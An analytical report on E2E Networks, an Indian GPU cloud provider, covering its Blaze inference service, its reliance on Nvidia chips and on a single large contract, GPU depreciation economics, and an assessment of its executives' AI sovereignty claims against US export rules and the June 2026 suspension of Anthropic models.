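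Blaze accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so developers can easily switch to E2E or leave it for another company that runs the same open models. E2E will therefore have to compete on price and speed. Hart reported that Blaze ran on the Blackwell cluster opened in May, which the Rs 1,000 crore contract also covers. The large customer may not use all of that capacity, but it is unclear how the chips are shared between that customer and Blaze.

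### Dependence on Nvidia and a few customers

Nvidia announced a partnership with E2E in February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi. Free Press Journal reported in a headline that E2E's shares then hit their "upper circuit", the largest rise the exchange allows in one day. The practical effects are harder to identify: the first B200s had reached Chennai a month before the announcement, and on the April and July calls management did not put a value on the partnership or say that it guaranteed a supply of chips. Blaze does use a lot of Nvidia's software as well as its chips.

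Dua calls E2E "vendor-neutral" and says that customers mostly want Nvidia chips so far, but that it would add other companies' chips if customers asked for them. This leaves E2E exposed to Nvidia's prices and delivery times and to American export rules, which a small buyer can do little about. Following demand is still the sensible choice, since an expensive chip that customers rent is better for E2E than an unpopular one that sits idle.

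E2E also depends heavily on one customer. The sovereign AI company's Rs 29 crore a month equals nearly 40% of E2E's average monthly revenue between July and September. If that company failed or stopped paying, E2E could rent the chips to somebody else, but only at the current market price. The customer would also be most tempted to renegotiate after rents had fallen, when E2E would most need the contract.

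An outage could put the same revenue at risk. E2E's Mumbai servers had what an analyst called a "major outage" in December 2025. When the analyst asked in January, Dua did not give the cause. He said that Mumbai was much smaller than E2E's sites in Chennai and around Delhi, that E2E had already planned to move customers out, and that it was spending more on reliability. He did not expect a material loss of revenue, and none is apparent in the results since then.

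Chennai matters far more, because E2E has put most of its new capacity there. Dua advises customers to spread their systems over several locations, which works for a website but not for a training cluster whose chips have to exchange data constantly. If the B200 cluster went down, E2E would lose about Rs 1 crore of billable time a day on the chips under the Rs 1,000 crore contract.

### Will the chips earn for six years?

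Dua says Indian company law sets a six-year period for writing off GPUs, but he expects them to earn revenue for seven or eight. He argues that each generation of chips settles at a price that suits some kinds of work, and that customers who have tested their software on one chip don't want to pay to test it again on another. A company running a small model may have no use for the newest chip.

Some evidence supports this. Customers still rent the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. In its IndiaAI bids, E2E priced the A100 at about 70% of the price of the much newer H100. H100 rents also rose in early 2026, though they should have been falling if the chip was about to become obsolete.

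But GPUs were scarce in 2026, and customers took whatever they could get. Old chips will be harder to rent out when supply catches up, and Dua expects both good and bad periods within any five or six years. In April, Varun Gandhi of Finavenue Growth Fund asked whether H200 rents had fallen by 30 to 40% in two years. Dua did not give a figure, but said that prices had been unusually high two years earlier and broadly stable since.

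E2E's profit on a chip depends on how much rent it still earns in its fourth, fifth and sixth years. Suppose a batch of B200s brings in Rs 250 crore in its first year with no idle time, and costs Rs 55 crore a year to run. If rents fall by 15% a year, E2E has about Rs 710 crore left after six years of running costs, more than the Rs 600 to 650 crore it paid for the chips. If they fall by 20% a year, it has about Rs 590 crore left, a loss even before interest. The long contract protects the first B200s from most of this risk. The roughly 3,000 Hoppers are more exposed because they are older and E2E rents many of them out for shorter periods.

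Shortening the fleet's assumed life to four years would add roughly Rs 40 crore to quarterly depreciation. That would have cut E2E's profit before tax for July to September 2026 from Rs 97 crore to around Rs 60 crore, and turned its small profit in the quarter to March into a loss.

### How big is E2E in India?

E2E is a fairly large supplier by Indian standards, but it could soon look small. Inc42 counted more than 17,000 GPUs installed under the IndiaAI Mission in mid-2025. E2E then had 3,900, most of them outside its commitment to the programme. India also had AI chips outside both the programme and E2E's fleet, so E2E had less than a fifth of the national total.

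Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026) reported in August that Yotta, another IndiaAI supplier, would order 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, which follows Blackwell, and 45,000 GB300s, a Blackwell type. The combined order is nearly 19 times the size of E2E's fleet. Yotta still has to pay for these chips, find power for them and get them running, and it was slow to install what it had promised IndiaAI in 2025. If Yotta succeeds, many more GPUs will be for rent in India by June 2029, when E2E's largest contract ends and E2E has to find a new price for three-year-old B200s.

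## What do E2E's leaders say about AI sovereignty and regulation, and does it hold up?

Tarun Dua argues that organisations should control the AI they depend on, and can do so by running open models on a domestic cloud such as E2E's. His warning about foreign models became more persuasive in June 2026, when an American government order led Anthropic to shut off two of its strongest models for nearly three weeks. But E2E's cloud is only partly sovereign, because it runs on American chips and most of the leading models it offers are foreign.

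### What Dua means by sovereignty

Dua's definition of sovereignty has changed over time. In an older SME Futures interview, *It's crucial to integrate AI and machine learning capabilities*, he used "data-sovereign" mainly to mean that E2E was Indian and kept its customers' data in Indian data centres. In E2E's transcript of the November 2025 earnings call, he described four levels of sovereignty. He gave a different list in January 2026.

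| | November 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data centres are in India | Data stays in India |
| Buildings | Ownership not mentioned | Indian companies own them |
| Computing equipment | An Indian company owns it | Not listed separately |
| Software | Home-built, or open source that E2E can redistribute | Mostly home-built or open source, without foreign compliance duties |
| Foreign law | Not listed separately | The cloud company doesn't answer to it |
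| Models | Indian models, with IndiaAI's support | Left to the IndiaAI Mission |
| Chips | Not mentioned | Left to India's semiconductor mission |

The addition of foreign law matters most commercially. Amazon can keep a customer's data in Mumbai, but as an American company it is still subject to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets American authorities demand data from companies under their jurisdiction even if the data is stored abroad. E2E can therefore distinguish itself from Amazon by having its headquarters in India, since both companies have data centres there.

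The January list also included chips for the first time, as the government's responsibility. That is reasonable, since a company with a few thousand GPUs can't build a semiconductor industry. But it means E2E could pass all of its own tests while every important chip in its data centres came from abroad.

By July, Dua was talking more about the customer than about India. He said customers of E2E's platform could decide how to deploy a model, how to fine-tune it (train it further for a particular job), what data it could use, and what it should remember or forget. This idea of sovereignty is more practical for a business, and it also suits E2E's foreign customers, who have no particular reason to care whether India is self-sufficient.

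### How sovereign is E2E's own cloud?

E2E's case for sovereignty is strongest on location and ownership. It is an Indian company, and Dua says its data centres are all in India. In January he answered the question of who owns the buildings by naming L&T, but he did not say whether Indian companies own all of E2E's other sites.

The evidence on software is more mixed. E2E built its own cloud platform and uses a lot of open-source code, which a foreign supplier can't easily take away. Bakshish Dutta, who runs sales, went further in *E2E Cloud Sovereign Infrastructure*, an undated TimesTech interview, saying that E2E's Sovereign Cloud Platform "eliminates reliance on foreign proprietary stacks". That is hard to reconcile with Blaze, E2E's pay-per-token service. According to Hart, E2E wrote parts of Blaze in CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary system for programming its chips. E2E owns that code but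 would have to rewrite it to run it on another company's chips.

Chips are the biggest problem for E2E's sovereignty claims. Dua said in January that Nvidia would remain the "vast majority" of the fleet in the near future, according to E2E's transcript. But Srishti Baweja, E2E's executive director for compliance and finance, said its infrastructure had "no foreign dependencies" in an interview for StartupTalky's *Built for India* that also promoted E2E's cluster of Nvidia H200s.

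A. S. Rajgopal, who runs the competitor NxtGen, has been more candid. NxtGen's low bid set the IndiaAI price for the H200. He also sells a "sovereign" cloud, but in Analytics Insight's *Building India's Sovereign AI & Cloud Backbone* he said India "cannot escape dependence on NVIDIA and AMD in the short term". He plans to buy from both companies and support Indian work on chips. Buying from AMD would help if Nvidia ran short of chips or raised its prices, but it wouldn't help much against an American export ban, because AMD is American too.

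E2E has also left making Indian models to others. Of the models on Blaze, DeepSeek is Chinese, and Gemma and Nemotron are American. Indian alternatives are starting to appear. Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026) reported in November that Soket AI and ZenteiQ, both backed by the IndiaAI Mission, had released models for coding, maths, science and research that can run offline.

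E2E's position on foreign law became more complicated when it set up its sales subsidiary in Delaware. American courts have authority over the subsidiary and could order it to hand over data it controls. Indian customers are probably at little risk if the subsidiary can't reach their data, but Dua did not explain on the July call how E2E separates the subsidiary from that data.

About 37% of E2E's revenue came from abroad in mid-2026. Those sales don't weaken an Indian customer's control over its data, but for the customers abroad, E2E is a foreign cloud. E2E or the Indian government could interrupt their service, which is the kind of risk Dua tells his customers to avoid. They presumably chose E2E for its prices, its service or the chips it had available.

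Partial sovereignty is still worth having. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, a Carnegie Endowment article on India and the United Arab Emirates, concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they don't have to depend on the United States or China. Some kinds of dependence are also more dangerous than others. A foreign company can switch off an online model immediately. If Washington stopped selling GPUs to India, the ones E2E has in Chennai would keep working, perhaps for years, though E2E would struggle to expand or find spare parts.

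### American chip rules

In November 2025 Anand B. of Ksema Wealth asked Dua whether President Trump's recent attempt to keep Nvidia's best Blackwell chips in the United States would threaten E2E. Dua replied that the question was "a bit above my pay grade". He said E2E did its best to follow Indian law and the law of the country its equipment came from, and made sure that only people who were allowed to use its services did so.

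It was a sensible answer for a company that needs to keep buying from Nvidia, but it was also an admission that American law reaches E2E's customers. If the United States forbids a company to use certain chips, E2E will refuse to rent them to it, even if the chips are in Chennai and Indian law allows it. Dua's January claim that E2E offers "complete sovereignty" from foreign law is therefore too strong, though it may be right about demands for Indian customers' data.

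Looser American export rules can also cause trouble for E2E. In January an analyst from InCred Capital asked what would happen now that the United States was allowing GPU exports to China. Dua expected more demand for computing and some shortage of chips, and said he was relying on E2E's partners for "full level of support". Chinese companies place far larger orders than E2E, so if the United States lets them buy, E2E could wait longer for its next delivery.

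The United States changed its rules again on 19 November 2026. It now requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese AI labs had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries, using the hardware without importing it. There is no known link between this rule and E2E, which held its latest results call a month before the rule took effect.

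### The argument against renting frontier models

Dua made his fullest case for sovereign AI at the start of the July 2026 call. The most capable models, known as frontier models, are mostly available only through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. In the transcript from E2E Networks, his argument runs roughly as follows:

- Customers do not own frontier models. They are "not owned, but only rented".
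- A government can cut off access for political reasons, and the developer can do so because it dislikes how a customer is using the model.
- Open models are now "very close behind".
- Organisations should therefore run open models on a cloud they control, such as E2E's.

E2E sells what Dua recommends here, and its business in India depends on people agreeing with him. Varun Gandhi, then at Fident Asset Management, had pointed out in November 2025 that if Indian companies sent their requests to models abroad, the computing would happen there and India would need fewer GPUs. Dua's argument should still be judged on its merits.

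Dua is right that customers only rent frontier models. But E2E's customers also rent, and E2E can cut them off if they don't pay or if the law requires it. The important difference is that they can take an "open-weight" model with them, because its developer publishes the numbers that training produced and anybody can download a copy. A customer who loses access to E2E can run the same model at another cloud company or on its own servers, while one who loses access to a closed model has to find a different model and test everything again.

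The political risk is real. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the American government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The US government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was minor and called the order a misunderstanding. Customers had no say, and access returned only on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Even then, MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the government had cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations, so foreign ones may have had to wait longer. Officials also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted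 partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) said the American restriction lent weight to a warning of "technological colonisation" from Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam AI, an Indian model developer. It contrasted Raghavan with Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, who wants India to lead the world in uses of AI. Dua's position is somewhere between the two. He wants Indian companies to build on other people's models, as long as they can keep a copy.

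His complaint about developers' own decisions has some support too. He objected to "someone sitting a couple of thousand miles away and judging you" for how you use AI, though he gave no example of an Indian customer whom a developer had cut off. Anthropic's statement shows how much control a developer has. The company required that customer data be kept for 30 days with Fable 5 to catch misuse, and acknowledged that many users found the model's safeguards too broad. A hospital or bank that can't let a foreign company keep its data for a month would have had to use something else.

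### Are open models close enough?

In November 2025, Dua was more precise about this than he was in July 2026. He said that open models could do 90% of what closed ones could after a delay of three to nine months. He did not say how he measured either figure. The delay is plausible, since in December 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind the best closed ones.

Whether that is "very close" depends on the work. Last spring's best model may be adequate for sorting documents or answering routine customer questions, but small differences add up over long tasks. Suppose a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 61% of these jobs, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about 36%. A few months' delay also matters more when models are improving quickly.

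The best open models also come from Chinese labs. A model running on E2E's machines doesn't need to send data to China, and its developer can't switch it off. But users may have trouble finding biases or security weaknesses that the developer left in the model, and they depend on the developer for new versions. If Chinese labs stopped releasing their best models, E2E's customers could keep using the old ones but would fall further behind over time.

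American policy could have a similar effect. In November 2026 The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot, a Chinese lab, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. If the sources are right, a rule aimed at Chinese companies could also slow the supply of new models to Indian companies.

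An analyst from Nirmal Bang Securities asked Dua in July about cheap Chinese models and whether AI was a bubble. Dua answered that it was still "day zero of AI", that most organisations had barely begun to adopt it, and that no single piece of news would change the whole industry. He did not discuss the Chinese models, which are probably good for E2E because they give customers something useful to run on its GPUs. But room for adoption to grow doesn't guarantee a profit for everyone who builds computing capacity. In the quarter to September 2025, more than half of E2E's own capacity was earning no revenue.

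### Who should follow his advice?

Dua's conclusion is strongest for organisations that have very sensitive data or could not go a day without their AI system, because they have good reasons to keep a model under their own control. They can do this without using a public cloud. Dutta says E2E can install its platform on a customer's own equipment or on machines with no outside connection.

For many other companies, the better choice is to rent the best model and keep an open one ready as a backup. A company that did this in June 2026 would have used a somewhat weaker model for 19 days, rather than all year if it had avoided Fable 5 altogether. The backup could have been another closed model, because the order did not affect Anthropic's other models. But a company that worried about a broader American ban would want an open backup on a cloud outside American control, which E2E could sell it.

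Customers have so far shown more interest in E2E's chips than in its sovereign software. In November 2025 Dua said he had "no immediate visibility" of revenue from the software, and in January he was still hoping for licence sales in the medium term. When an analyst asked in July whether sovereign work earned better margins and whether the private cloud business had started to grow, Dua talked about E2E's larger capacity and answered neither question. The Rs 1,000 crore contract with a "sovereign AI company" is much better evidence of demand, though it is mainly for time on Blackwell GPUs.

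### Data protection law and public bodies

E2E's other leaders talk about sovereignty mostly as a way to comply with the law, especially the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. Dutta told TimesTech that the Act lets companies send personal data only to countries the Indian government has approved, which makes a sovereign cloud "a strategic imperative". But the Act, as Parliament passed it, lets companies send data to any country the government has not restricted, which gives them a much weaker reason to leave a foreign cloud.

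Baweja told StartupTalky that India's new data protection laws "demand jurisdictional control" as well as local storage. She said E2E's platform would protect sensitive data from foreign oversight, and that the company was preparing tools and guidance to help customers comply. The Act does not require anyone to use an Indian-owned cloud, though a customer may prefer one because it reduces the risk of a foreign court demanding its data.

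The argument works better in some industries. Mohammed Imran, the chief technology officer, told Shrikanth G in the interview *E2E Cloud Powers India's AI Vision with Sovereign Cloud Platform* that data localisation and jurisdiction were "non-negotiable" in finance, healthcare and government. He is right about localisation for payments, because the Reserve Bank of India has required companies to store payment data in India since 2018. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also have data centres in India, so they can meet such a rule too.

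All three executives want more work from public bodies. Dutta cites E2E's government approval as a reason to trust it, and Baweja and Imran both promote its role in the IndiaAI Mission. In these interviews, none of them asks for a specific change to public procurement, such as a preference for Indian-owned clouds.

They also don't discuss AI safety or how the government should regulate AI models, and Dua raised neither subject on the November, January or July calls. His complaint about distant companies judging their customers comes closest, but he treated that judgement only as a business risk. Checking customers also helps a developer notice when somebody is using its model to find software vulnerabilities or plan an attack. When a customer runs an open model privately, the developer can't see how it is used, and the customer can often train the safeguards away. Dua did not say who should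 watch for misuse in that case. The only check he described was on whether the law allows a customer to use E2E's services.
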